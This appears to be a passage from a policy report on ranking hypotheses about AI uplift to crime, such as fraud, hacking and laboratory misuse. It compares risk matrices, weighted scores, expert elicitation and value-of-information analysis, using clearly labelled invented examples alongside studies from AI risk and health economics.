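The study also has to be precise enough to inform this regulator's choice. A result as uncertain as the Cambridge trial's, which was compatible with both a loss and a doubling, would not help. A study's value of information depends on how likely it is to change the choice and how much would be gained if it did.

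Two other hypotheses show how the link can fail:

| | Invoice fraud | Hacking of government departments | Laboratory work on viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Chatbots at least double beginners' success | AI lets unskilled hackers break in | A new model gives novices a large advantage |
| Who decides | Bank regulator (invented) | Ministers | The model's developer |
| Options | Delay first payments or not | Apply new cybersecurity rules to government services or not | Release with existing or stronger safeguards |
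| Deadline | September 2027 | A promised review, with no date yet | Before release |
| Result that would change the choice | A doubling or more | Probably none | Clear evidence of large uplift |

The government has promised to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. But Burnham already thinks AI tools probably enabled a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Ministers who accept that the threat is serious are more likely to base their choice on the cost of the rules and the weakness of departments' defences, which an uplift study would not measure. In the laboratory case, a result could matter a lot, but a full trial of the new model would finish long after its planned release. The developer would have to rely on a trial of an earlier model and on cheaper tests of how much the new one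 has improved.

Many hypotheses fail on the first question because nobody has the power to act. The MPs' committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, the AI Security Institute to supply the evidence and a new regulator to enforce the rules. The regulator could delay or prohibit a model's release, but it doesn't exist yet. The committee's list of ten weaknesses in the current system starts with the lack of definitions of unacceptable harm and of thresholds for risk. Without these, a funder has to ask which result would persuade a minister.

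A promise that the government might regulate AI is not specific enough to justify a full trial. In October, the UK government said it was considering stronger protections. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, who objected that the government had offered no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on AI developers.

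### Whom official priorities leave out

Some people object to giving official priorities this much influence, because governments and companies don't choose them only by looking at harm. One worry is that priorities follow headlines. Britain announced its extra AI funding on 24 October 2026, two days after governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, links concern about AI to a series of such incidents. The timing fits this worry, but the incidents were also real evidence about hacking, so reacting to them was not necessarily a mistake. Headlines explain the biosecurity money less well, since the incidents in the article were all about computer security.

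Departmental boundaries are a clearer problem. The institute's work on crime covers activity that could harm British citizens, so a study of fraud that mainly affects people in Nigeria would be hard to justify, even if AI made the fraud much worse. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reports that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, criticised the decision to drop bias and free speech. In Europe, early drafts of the EU code included violations of fundamental rights among the main risks, but the third draft moved them to a secondary category. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the drafters reasoned that developers can't know every use of their models, so the businesses that build products with them should be responsible. That reasoning assigns responsibility without showing that the harm is smaller, and the victims lose out if those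 businesses don't do the work.

Commercial interest could also distort priorities. Companies choose their own thresholds, and the institute needs their goodwill to get early access to models. The press release announcing the institute's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth. All this gives the institute a reason to avoid awkward studies, though it doesn't show that the institute has done so.

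However, research prevents little harm if nobody is placed to act on it. A study that proved chatbots help employers discriminate would not protect any applicants if its only readers had no power over employers or AI companies. A security institute also lacks the contacts and expertise to do such a study well. These are good reasons for the institute to leave the subject to an equality regulator, but only if that regulator has the money and staff to take it up.

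The reply also assumes that the possible decisions are fixed, but evidence sometimes persuades people to create new ones. Burnham used the institute's letter to argue for an international agreement, even though the letter didn't answer a question in a bill already before Parliament. But most researchers don't brief a prime minister, so a funder who hopes a study will create a new decision should be able to say who would act on it.

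A funder can reduce the danger by estimating plausibility and impact for every hypothesis on the list before filtering out those outside its remit. If an excluded hypothesis would have ranked near the top, the funder can pass it to an organisation that can act on it, or tell ministers what the remit is excluding. Filtering first would save analysts some time, but nobody would find out which high-ranking hypotheses had been excluded.

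## Scoring and ranking the hypotheses

A funder who has a probability, a yearly harm and a possible decision for each hypothesis still has to rank them. Many organisations do this with scores, which are quick and need little mathematics. Four invented hypotheses show how scores work and where they go wrong. For real hypotheses, the probabilities would come from intelligence signals and earlier tests, and the harm figures from a risk model.

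| | Invented hypothesis | Probability that it is true | Yearly harm if true | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text models aid romance fraud | 0.9 | £90m | £81m |
| B | Voice cloning aids the impersonation of executives | 0.5 | £80m | £40m |
| C | Chat assistants help novices with hazardous laboratory work | 0.05 | £1,000m | £50m |
| D | Coding agents help low-skilled extortion groups | 0.7 | £50m | £35m |

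Expected harm is the probability multiplied by the yearly harm, so for C it is 0.05 × £1,000 million = £50 million. By expected harm, the order is A, C, B, D.

### Grids, weights and comparisons

The most familiar scoring tool is the risk matrix, a grid with plausibility along one side and impact along the other. Suppose the funder divides plausibility into equal fifths, so that a probability below 0.2 scores 1 and one of 0.8 or more scores 5. The impact bands go up by powers of ten, so less than £1 million a year scores 1, £10 million to just under £100 million scores 3, and £1 billion or more scores 5. The funder then multiplies the two scores.

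| | Plausibility score | Impact score | Product | Rank by score | Rank by expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 4 |

The order is now A, D, B, C. C and D have swapped places, although the evidence is the same.

To include more than two considerations, a funder can score each hypothesis on every criterion, multiply each score by a weight and add up the results. Suppose policymakers' demand for an answer scores 3 for A and B, 5 for C and 4 for D. With weights of 40% for plausibility, 40% for impact and 20% for demand, the totals are 3.8 for A, 3.6 for D, 3.4 for C and 3.0 for B. If the funder moves ten percentage points of weight from plausibility to impact, C rises from third to first. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post, warns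 that both the scores and the weights can be highly subjective.

Adding scores also lets a high impact score make up for a negligible probability. C would keep the same total even if its probability were one in a million, because it would still score 1 for plausibility and 5 for impact.

The choice of criteria can matter as much as the weights. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, more than about any other crime, and 24,768 about business email compromise. But phishing isn't among IC3's ten costliest crimes, while business email compromise is second, at $3 billion. A funder would therefore pick phishing if they scored prevalence but not if they scored losses.

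In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had experts rank possible AI security projects by importance and, separately, by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI ranked first for importance, while a hub for security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Keeping the two lists separate seems wise, because a single score would have hidden the reason for each project's position.

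Their study also shows that the people who design the exercise can have a stake in its results. Standards for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and three of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and helped design the interviews and workshop. They disclose this conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. People who run uplift studies for a living have a similar conflict, so they should not be the only ones scoring uplift hypotheses.

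Some methods ask people to compare hypotheses instead of scoring them. In pairwise ranking, judges say which of two hypotheses matters more, and the organisers count how often each one wins. Comparing every pair takes six comparisons for four hypotheses, but 1,770 for sixty. The results can also be circular. If one judge prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and a third C to A to B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

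Groups can instead rate a whole list and revise their ratings together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. As in the IDEA protocol, the experts could change their ratings after seeing each other's reasons. They did so anonymously, which makes it harder for a senior person to sway the group.

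### University College London's ranking of AI-enabled crimes

*AI-enabled future crime* (Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-day workshop that University College London (UCL) held in February 2019 to rank ways in which criminals and terrorists might exploit AI over the following 15 years. Of the 31 delegates, 14 came from universities, 7 from companies and 10 from public bodies, including the Home Office, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre. The organisers had collected possible crimes from research papers, news reports and fiction, and the delegates could add their own.

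Working in small mixed groups, the delegates judged each crime on four criteria:

- *Harm* to victims or society.
- *Criminal profit*, including aims other than money, such as terror.
- *Achievability*, or how feasible the crime would be.
- *Defeatability*, where, confusingly, a high rating meant that the crime was hard to stop.

Each group had a board for each criterion, with 16 squares in seven columns of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The groups wrote the crimes on sticky notes and arranged them from least to most worrying. Each end had only one square, so a group had to pick out the extreme cases but didn't have to put the middling ones in exact order. The groups rated each criterion separately, so they judged the harm of a far-fetched crime as if it had succeeded.

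The researchers scored the columns from −3 to +3, merged similar crimes, averaged the groups' scores and put the four criteria on a common scale. They then measured how likely a crime was to succeed by adding achievability to defeatability, and how bad it would be by adding harm to profit. The final score was the lower of these two sums. A crime with +2 for likelihood and −1 for consequences therefore scored −1, so a fairly harmless crime could not rank highly just because it was easy to commit.

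| Concern | Crimes |
|---|---|
| High | Audio and video impersonation (the top result), driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disrupting AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, AI-written fake news |
| Medium | Military robots, fraudulent "AI" products, poisoning training data, learning-based cyberattacks, autonomous attack drones, cutting people off from online services, tricking face recognition, market manipulation |
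| Low | Exploiting biased algorithms, burglar robots, evading AI detection, fake reviews, AI-assisted stalking, forgery of art or music (the bottom result) |

The paper gives the total as 18 but describes 20 crimes. UCL's press release, *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), also gives the number as 20.

Taking the lower sum is better than adding everything up, but counting profit as part of a crime's consequences is odd. Profit is mainly a motive, so in a risk model it would affect the number of attempts. The boards also produce only relative ratings, so some crime has to take the top square even if all of them are trivial. Caldwell and colleagues acknowledge that the crimes varied in scale and specificity, and that they were unsure how to weight the four criteria.

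The exercise also ranked threats rather than uplift hypotheses. It did not assess how much AI would add to what criminals could already do, although a terrorist, for example, can already drive an ordinary car into a crowd. Even for choosing which crimes to prevent, Caldwell and colleagues suggest a different ranking, which favours crimes that are both harmful and easy to defeat. Attack drones would rank high by that measure, because physical barriers can often stop them.

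More than seven years later, the delegates' top choice has held up well. Tech Digest's *Over 4 in 5 AI fraud cases in 2025 involved deepfakes* (2026) reports that Cybernews found deepfakes in 179 of the 346 incidents that the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025, and in 107 of the 132 fraud cases. This count probably overstates deepfakes' share of AI-enabled crime, because people can recognise a fake celebrity video more easily than a chatbot-written email.

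But audio and video impersonation was too broad a category to guide a study. One of the delegates' examples was impersonating children to get money from their elderly parents. According to PPC Land, the FBI recorded a little over $5 million of losses in 2025 from scams that use cloned voices of relatives in distress. That is less than 1% of the $893 million in losses from AI-enabled scams given in KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), although many victims don't know whether a criminal used AI. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* reports that one employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about £19 million after a video call with fake executives, a fraud that *Deepfake Media Forensics* dates to 2024. Testing whether voice cloning deceives parents or finance staff would take two different studies, and the harms at stake are very different.

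Other parts of the ranking now look less accurate. The delegates put learning-based cyberattacks in the middle group, partly because they doubted that such attacks were achievable, but AI agents have since done most of the work in real intrusions. Driverless vehicles look like a more distant problem. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will affect digital crimes such as fraud first, because robbery, burglary and assault also require robots that criminals can get hold of. But the delegates were looking as far ahead as 2034, so they may still be right about vehicles.

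The list's most serious failure is that it has no category for AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* describes as already being produced, in some cases by the thousand. No ranking method can correct for a hypothesis missing from the list.

### Why scores mislead

In the invented example, A, B and D all score 3 for impact, although A would do £90 million of harm a year and D only £50 million. Their order therefore depends only on plausibility, which is why D ranks above B. The plausibility scale causes a similar problem for C, whose product would be 5 whether its probability were 0.001 or 0.19, although its expected harm would be £1 million in the first case and £190 million in the second.

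*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) calls this "range compression". It shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the highest rating for frequency, but the ten-pound leak would be rated more severe and so get a higher priority. Yet the one-ounce leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

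Krisper also objects to multiplying the scores at all. The numbers on such a scale only show an order, so a 4 need not mean twice as much as a 2, and renumbering the levels can change the ranking. Suppose the funder numbers the impact levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, which arguably fits them better because each level covers harms ten times as large as the one below. The products become 500 for A, 300 for B, 10,000 for C and 400 for D, and C moves from last place to first. This exaggerates C's importance, because C's harm is at the bottom of its level and A's is near the top of its own.

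Cox's most worrying result for uplift hypotheses is about risks whose probability tends to fall as their severity rises. For these, he finds, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because it leads to worse decisions than choosing at random. Suppose a grid has two levels on each side, with cut-offs at a probability of 0.5 and a harm of £50 million:

| Probability | Yearly harm | Rating | Expected harm |
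|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (high) | £15m (low) | Medium | £9m |
| 0.4 (low) | £35m (low) | Low | £14m |
| 0.15 (low) | £60m (high) | Medium | £9m |

The lowest-rated hypothesis has the highest expected harm. Lists of uplift hypotheses probably have this pattern, because fraud with a chatbot is common but each case does fairly little harm, while a successful biological attack would be very rare but very harmful.

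The levels can be ambiguous too. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. American officials value a life at $8.75 million, so a million deaths would equal $8.75 trillion, almost 90 times the financial threshold. The researchers acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent. Two experts could therefore give a risk the same rating while imagining very different amounts of harm.

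Scores near a boundary are also easy to manipulate. An adviser who wants D to get funding can make it tie with A by raising its probability from 0.7 to 0.8, a change small enough to be hard to challenge. This matters because people also use matrices to justify proposals, as Pickering notes in *Risk matrices*.

### When simple scores are good enough

Talbot (2018), a risk management practitioner, defends matrices as a way to get timely results from a workshop. He argues that they keep participants on track, make priorities more consistent and present complicated information concisely. He also thinks the discussion they encourage is sometimes more useful than the rating. The UCL exercise supports the point about speed, since it produced judgements on about twenty crimes in two days, whereas one of SaferAI's risk models can take up to a month of part-time work.

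Scores are also transparent. A minister can see that C came last because it scored 1 for plausibility, and can dispute that score without understanding a simulation.

Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings but objects that they study matrices without the discussion and judgement that accompany them in practice. The objection is reasonable, since a sensible committee would notice that a hypothesis about mass casualties had come last and ask why. However, Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, so the benefits of using them well are also largely unproven.

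Writing down a range for C's probability, such as "between 0.01 and 0.2", takes no longer than choosing a score and preserves more of what the adviser believes. A score of 1 means only that the probability is somewhere below 0.2, and it treats everything in that range as the same. The best argument for scores is that an exact probability, such as 0.05, looks like a measurement when it is often a guess, but a score is also a guess.

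Scores therefore seem most useful for a first sort of a long list. If one hypothesis is both more plausible and more harmful than another, as A is compared with B and D, it has the higher expected harm whatever numbers the funder attaches to the levels. But scores alone can't determine whether C ranks above A, or B above D, because in each pair one hypothesis is more plausible and the other more harmful. A funder can use scores to set aside hypotheses that are low on both criteria, and then estimate numbers for the rest. Any hypothesis with the top score for impact should get a numerical estimate, however implausible it looks, because the lowest plausibility level covers such a wide range.

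### Reporting ranks with their uncertainty

Numbers can also mislead if a funder reports only one ranking. Suppose advisers' estimates of C's probability range from 0.01 to 0.2, with as many between 0.01 and 0.02 as between 0.1 and 0.2. C's expected harm then ranges from £10 million to £200 million, so C could rank anywhere from last to first even if the other three figures are exactly right.

| C's probability | C's expected harm | C's rank | Share of advisers |
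|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.035 | Below £35m | 4 | 42% |
| 0.035 to 0.04 | £35m to £40m | 3 | 4% |
| 0.04 to 0.081 | £40m to £81m | 2 | 24% |
| Above 0.081 | Above £81m | 1 | 30% |

The single estimate of 0.05 ranks C second, but only about a quarter of the advisers would rank it there. Most would rank it first or last. Reporting only that C ranks second would hide this disagreement. The table shows that the advisers need to discuss whether C's probability is above or below about 8%.

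The order of B and D is uncertain because their expected harms, £40 million and £35 million, are too close together for estimates this rough. If each harm figure has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is only a 59% chance that B's expected harm is higher than D's, compared with an 88% chance that A's is higher than B's. The order is more certain than this if the same analyst made all the estimates and tends to exaggerate, since exaggerating every figure by the same proportion doesn't change the order.

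The top items in real rankings often have similar scores. In the Delphi study, the five most severe risks had average ratings between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 12.8% for false information (8.9% to 18.1%), so even these intervals overlap slightly. The intervals measure only how much the average might change with a different sample of experts. If experts in general are wrong about AI, the true uncertainty is larger.

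A report should also state who gave the ratings. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth. This risk ranked 20th for severity, which experts rated only for the risks they knew about. The researchers suggest that risks outside people's own fields may seem more salient, or that the severity scale missed something the experts cared about.

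Reporting groups instead of ranks can avoid false precision. Caldwell and colleagues at UCL sorted the crimes into columns and advised readers to treat those in the same column as similarly concerning. For the invented hypotheses, the summary would put A first, B and D tied below it, and C listed separately with its range. The funder can then choose between B and D on other grounds, such as which study is cheaper or would finish before a decision.

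## What a study is worth: the value of information

Ranking hypotheses by expected harm shows a funder where the danger probably is, but not where a study would help. Hypothesis A, about romance fraud, has the highest expected harm of the four invented hypotheses. But if the authorities already have good reason to act against it, and no likely result would stop them, a study of A would waste money. A study has decision value only if at least one possible result would change what somebody does. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after the study instead of before it.

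### Perfect information

The calculation needs five numbers for each hypothesis:

- *p*, the probability that the hypothesis is true
- *H*, the yearly harm if it is true and nobody acts
- *e*, the share of that harm that a countermeasure would avert
- *c*, the yearly cost of the countermeasure
- *k*, the cost of the study.

Hypothesis B is about criminals who clone executives' voices, and the countermeasure might be a rule that banks phone a known number before making a large transfer. For simplicity, we assume that the countermeasure is useless if the hypothesis is false, and that the study informs one year's decision.

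Without a study, the decision-maker can either do nothing, which gains 0, or pay for the countermeasure, which gains *p·e·H − c* on average. The better option is worth the larger of these two numbers, written max(0, *p·e·H − c*).

Now suppose that an infallible study comes first. If the hypothesis is true, the countermeasure gains *eH − c*, and the decision-maker buys it only if that is more than zero. If the hypothesis is false, they keep their money. Since the first case has probability *p*, the expected gain is *p*·max(0, *eH − c*). The difference between the two situations is the value of perfect information:

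*p·max(0, eH − c) − max(0, p·e·H − c)*

| | Probability (*p*) | Harm averted if true (*eH*) | Cost of countermeasure (*c*) | Gain from deciding now | Gain with perfect information | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | £45m | £10m | £30.5m | £31.5m | £1m |
| B | 0.5 | £40m | £20m | £0 | £10m | £10m |
| C | 0.05 | £500m | £40m | £0 | £23m | £23m |
| D | 0.7 | £5m | £10m | £0 | £0 | £0 |

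The countermeasure averts half the harm for A, B and C, but only a tenth for D.

A is already worth acting on. Perfect information about A is worth £1 million, because it would help only in the one case in ten where A is false, by saving the £10 million cost of the countermeasure. D would not be worth acting on even if it were certain to be true, because the only available countermeasure costs £10 million and would avert £5 million of harm.

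Hypothesis C, about novices and hazardous laboratory work, is the most valuable to resolve. At present its countermeasure does not seem worth funding, because it costs £40 million and would avert £25 million of harm on average. But there is a 5% chance that C is true, in which case the countermeasure would bring a net gain of £460 million. The countermeasure for B would break even on average, since it costs £20 million and would avert £20 million of harm.

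Dividing *c* by *eH* gives the break-even probability, above which the countermeasure is worth buying. It is 22% for A, 50% for B and 8% for C. D has no break-even probability, because its countermeasure wouldn't be worth buying even if the hypothesis were certain to be true.

### Studies that can be wrong

Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose that a study of any of these hypotheses detects uplift 70% of the time when it exists and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is none. Out of 1,000 hypotheses like C, 50 would be true and 950 false. Studies would detect about 35 of the true ones and raise false alarms on about 95 of the false ones. Only 35 of the 130 positive results would be right, so by Bayes' rule a positive result would raise the probability of C from 5% to about 27%.

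The value of the study follows in a few steps:

1. The chance of a positive result is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.13.
2. After a positive result, the probability of C is 0.035 / 0.13 = 0.269. This is well above the 8% break-even point, so the decision-maker acts and gains 0.269 × £500m − £40m = £94.6m on average.
3. After a null result, the probability of C is 0.015 / 0.87 = 0.017. This is below 8%, so the decision-maker does nothing and gains nothing.
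4. The study is worth 0.13 × £94.6m = £12.3m. It costs £8 million, which leaves £4.3 million.

*The Last Expectation* (2026) gives the general formula in terms of costs instead of gains. The value of a measurement is the expected cost of the best decision available now, minus the expected cost of the best decision after the measurement, averaged over its possible results.

| | Break-even probability | After a positive result | After a null result | Value of study | Cost of study (*k*) | Value after cost |
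|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22% | 98% | 75% | £0 | £0.5m | −£0.5m |
| B | 50% | 88% | 25% | £6m | £1m | £5m |
| C | 8% | 27% | 1.7% | £12.3m | £8m | £4.3m |
| D | None | 94% | 44% | £0 | £1m | −£1m |

B now ranks first because its study is much cheaper. Perfect information about A had a small value, but A's study has none, because A would still be 75% likely after a null result and the decision-maker would act anyway. With the same rate of false alarms, a study would have to detect true uplift more than 97% of the time before a null result could justify doing nothing about A.

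The same arithmetic helps decide how strict a study's statistical standards should be. C's study is worth £10.7 million less than perfect information. Missed uplift accounts for £6.9 million of this (a 5% chance that C is true × a 30% chance of missing it × £460 million), and false alarms account for the other £3.8 million (95% × 10% × £40 million). Suppose the researchers cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, the threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims, without recruiting more participants. In a one-sided test, the chance of detecting true uplift would fall from 70% to about 22%, and the study would be worth only £4.9 million, less than it costs. A strict threshold makes more sense when acting on a false alarm costs more than missing true uplift.

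### How health researchers use the method

Medical research funders also have more questions than they can afford to study. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, note that funders mostly set priorities by consensus among experts and other interested parties, which can be opaque and open to lobbying. Some funders instead favour the diseases that do the most harm. This helps them identify neglected areas, but not choose which study to run within them. Similarly, an uplift funder who considered only expected harm would choose A.

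The fullest practical guidance comes from a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, recommend starting with a model of the decision and a probability distribution for every uncertain input. Analysts then work through four quantities:

- The *expected value of perfect information* is the most that any research could be worth. If it is less than the cost of research, the analysis stops there.
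- The *expected value of partial perfect information* is the value of knowing one input, or a group of inputs, exactly. It shows which of them to study.
- The *expected value of sample information* is the value of a particular study with a particular design and size, like the £12.3 million for C.
- The *expected net benefit of sampling* subtracts the study's cost, like the £4.3 million for C. The best design is the one with the highest figure.

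In a simple example, Fenwick and colleagues compare three treatments. The best choice on current evidence gives 13 units of health per patient on average, and a doctor who always knew the right treatment would achieve 15, so perfect information is worth two units per patient. If 100 patients a year face the choice for five years, the total is 943 units after discounting future benefits, or $47 million if each unit is valued at $50,000.

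The number of people affected can matter more than the degree of uncertainty. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies* includes an Irish analysis of a leukaemia treatment for six children a year. Perfect information about the treatment was worth only €314,455, and few research programmes could cost less than that.

Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, apply a simplified version to HIV self-testing in Malawi. On the available evidence, a self-testing programme would prevent about 108,000 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equivalent to a lost year of healthy life, after subtracting the health that the same money could have bought elsewhere. But the programme would do more harm than good if it cost more than $9.98 per eligible person or if it led to a diagnosis for fewer than 5% of the people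 it targeted, and there was about a one-in-three chance of each.

The researchers compared a one-year study of costs with a three-year study of diagnoses:

| Extra DALYs averted | Cost study | Diagnosis study |
|---|---|---|
| If results were immediate | 89,000 | 42,000 |
| If the programme runs during the study | 66,000 | 12,000 |
| If the programme waits for the study | 67,000 | −20,000 |

The cost study was clearly the better choice, although both studies had the same chance of changing the decision. Waiting three years for the diagnosis study would have been worse than starting the programme without any research. The figures are based on the assumption that each study would settle its question completely, which tends to make them too high. But Woods and colleagues warn that the middle row underestimates the benefits, because it leaves out any gains from self-testing that would last if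 the programme were later stopped.

Delay can be just as expensive for uplift studies. If the authorities waited a year for a trial before acting on A, they would lose £30.5 million in expected benefits, on top of the cost of the trial. If they waited for a trial on C, they would lose no expected benefits, because they wouldn't act yet anyway.

How long a result stays useful also matters. Fenwick and colleagues criticise health studies for assuming, without much justification, that a decision will remain relevant for 10 to 20 years. A result about a particular AI model may be out of date in one or two years. If the results in the invented example stayed useful for two years instead of one, the study for C would be worth about £24.6 million and the study for B about £12 million. After costs, C would then be ahead, with £16.6 million against £11 million for B.

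Researchers also use the method to design a trial once they have chosen the question. *The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)* estimates the value of possible follow-ups to a British trial of a way to check whether patients really are allergic to penicillin. Recruiting 1,267 more people, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a difference in treatment failure, would cost £2.37 million. Recruiting 840 would cost £1.85 million and have the highest net value, £241.7 million, but that is only £0.2 million more than the larger trial. What the trial measured mattered much more. The larger trial would have a net value of £17.2 million if it collected only clinical outcomes, and £241.5 million if it also recorded costs and quality of life. In an uplift study, a cheap extra measurement, such as how much time AI saves each attacker, could be worth more than extra participants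 if the decision depends on it.

### SaferAI's proposal

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI propose focusing AI risk assessment effort on the experiments with the highest value of information. They suggest finding these by calculating which uncertain input most affects the upper end of the risk estimate, or by looking for the disagreement between experts that most affects the result. They expect these methods to pick out quantities at first, such as the number of attackers.

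However, they describe the best experiments as those that "could most increase or decrease the uncertainty around the risk", which is slightly different from decision value. Suppose a regulator will require new safeguards if expected damage exceeds £100 million a year. A study that narrows an estimate from £10–50 million to £20–30 million removes a lot of uncertainty but leaves the regulator's choice unchanged. One that narrows an estimate from £80–120 million to £85–95 million removes about the same amount, but it settles the choice because the whole range is now below the threshold. Fenwick and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where eliminating a large uncertainty is worth nothing if it doesn't affect the decision.

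SaferAI could fix this fairly easily, because Murray and colleagues also want to use their models to set thresholds for acceptable risk. The value of an experiment would then depend on how likely it is to move an estimate across a threshold. It would be harder to get someone with the power to act to adopt the thresholds first.

### When the inputs are guesses

An obvious objection is that all five inputs are guesses, so the result is a guess too. C shows how serious this can be. The advisers' estimates of its probability ranged from 0.01 to 0.2, and the value of the study changes completely over that range:

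| Probability of C | Value of study | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | £0 | −£8m |
| 0.03 | £5.8m | −£2.2m |
| 0.05 | £12.3m | £4.3m |
| 0.08 | £22.1m | £14.1m |
| 0.12 | £15.1m | £7.1m |
| 0.20 | £1.2m | −£6.8m |

The study's value peaks at the break-even probability of 8% and falls on both sides. At 1%, even a positive result would leave C too unlikely to justify the countermeasure. At 20%, the authorities should already be acting, and a null result would barely be enough to change that decision. The study is worth its cost between about 3.7% and 16%, and roughly half of the advisers' estimates fall in that range. C overtakes B at 5.2%, so B's lead depends on the difference between 5.0% and 5.2%, and no adviser could defend so fine a distinction. If the funder used the average of the advisers' estimates, about 6.3%, C would lead comfortably.

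The effectiveness of countermeasures is at least as uncertain, and researchers have given it much less attention than they have given uplift. If the countermeasure for C averted 35% of the harm instead of 50%, the study of C would no longer be worth its cost.

But other conclusions hold for almost any plausible inputs. Studying A has no value at any probability above 46%, assuming the other figures are right. Studying D has no value at any probability unless somebody finds a better countermeasure or the harm is at least twice the estimate. A funder therefore has good reason to reject A and D, but can't reliably choose between B and C using this method. Eliminating half the list is useful, especially because A has the highest expected harm and the funder would otherwise have started there.

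Woods and colleagues use guesses similarly. Where evidence is missing, they suggest trying different assumptions to see which would make a study worthwhile, then asking whether those assumptions are believable. Their own result depends on the assumption that $500 spent elsewhere on HIV would avert one DALY. If the figure were $138, based on Malawi's general health spending, self-testing would be a poor use of money even under optimistic assumptions. Research on it would then be worth nothing, as it is for the decision-maker facing D.

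Fenwick and colleagues point out that leaving out an input because nobody has data on it treats it as if it were known exactly, when it probably needs the widest range. They concede that no analysis can include possibilities nobody has thought of, and that a surprising result sometimes changes a whole field. This is a reason to fund some exploratory work, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two proposed trials.

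The method also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about averages. Some governments would pay more than £40 million to remove a 5% chance of a £500 million loss, even though the expected loss is £25 million. Such a government might want the countermeasure for C now, without a study. A funder can allow for this by giving more weight to catastrophic harm, but should do so openly and for every hypothesis.

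### When deciders ignore the result

The formula assumes that people act on results, but they often don't. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their official communications. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted. They were more likely to adopt a change to a communication they already sent, which suggests that inertia was a major reason for the low adoption.

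A study's value is proportional to the chance that decision-makers follow its result, assuming they otherwise do what they would have done anyway. C's study needs at least a 65% chance of being followed to justify its £8 million cost, while B's needs only 17%. At 27%, the figure for cities, B's study would be worth £0.6 million after its cost, and C's would lose £4.7 million. That figure is only a loose guide, because some of the tested changes presumably didn't work and the cities were right to drop them. But it supports favouring cheap studies when nobody has promised to act on the results.

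Information can't have negative value for someone who uses it properly, but a funder can't assume that everyone will, and overreacting to a result can be worse than ignoring it. If ministers felt obliged to act on any positive finding, a study of D would lead them to buy a countermeasure that isn't worth its price, causing an average loss of £2.75 million before counting the cost of the study. If a regulator treated a null result on A as proof that chatbots don't help romance fraudsters, and dropped the countermeasure, the study would leave the public about £8.6 million worse off on average.

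Research funders don't always follow the calculation either. Carlson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review*, calculated the value of nine proposed trials for SWOG, an American cancer research network. The estimates ranged from −$2.1 billion to $16.46 billion. Most of the negative estimates were for trials of expensive drugs whose expected benefits were worth less than their price. SWOG's committee scored each proposal before and after seeing its estimate. It changed eight of the nine scores, but didn't change any of its decisions to approve or reject a proposal. The proposal with the highest estimated value, for cancers of unknown origin, had the worst initial score, and the committee left that score unchanged.

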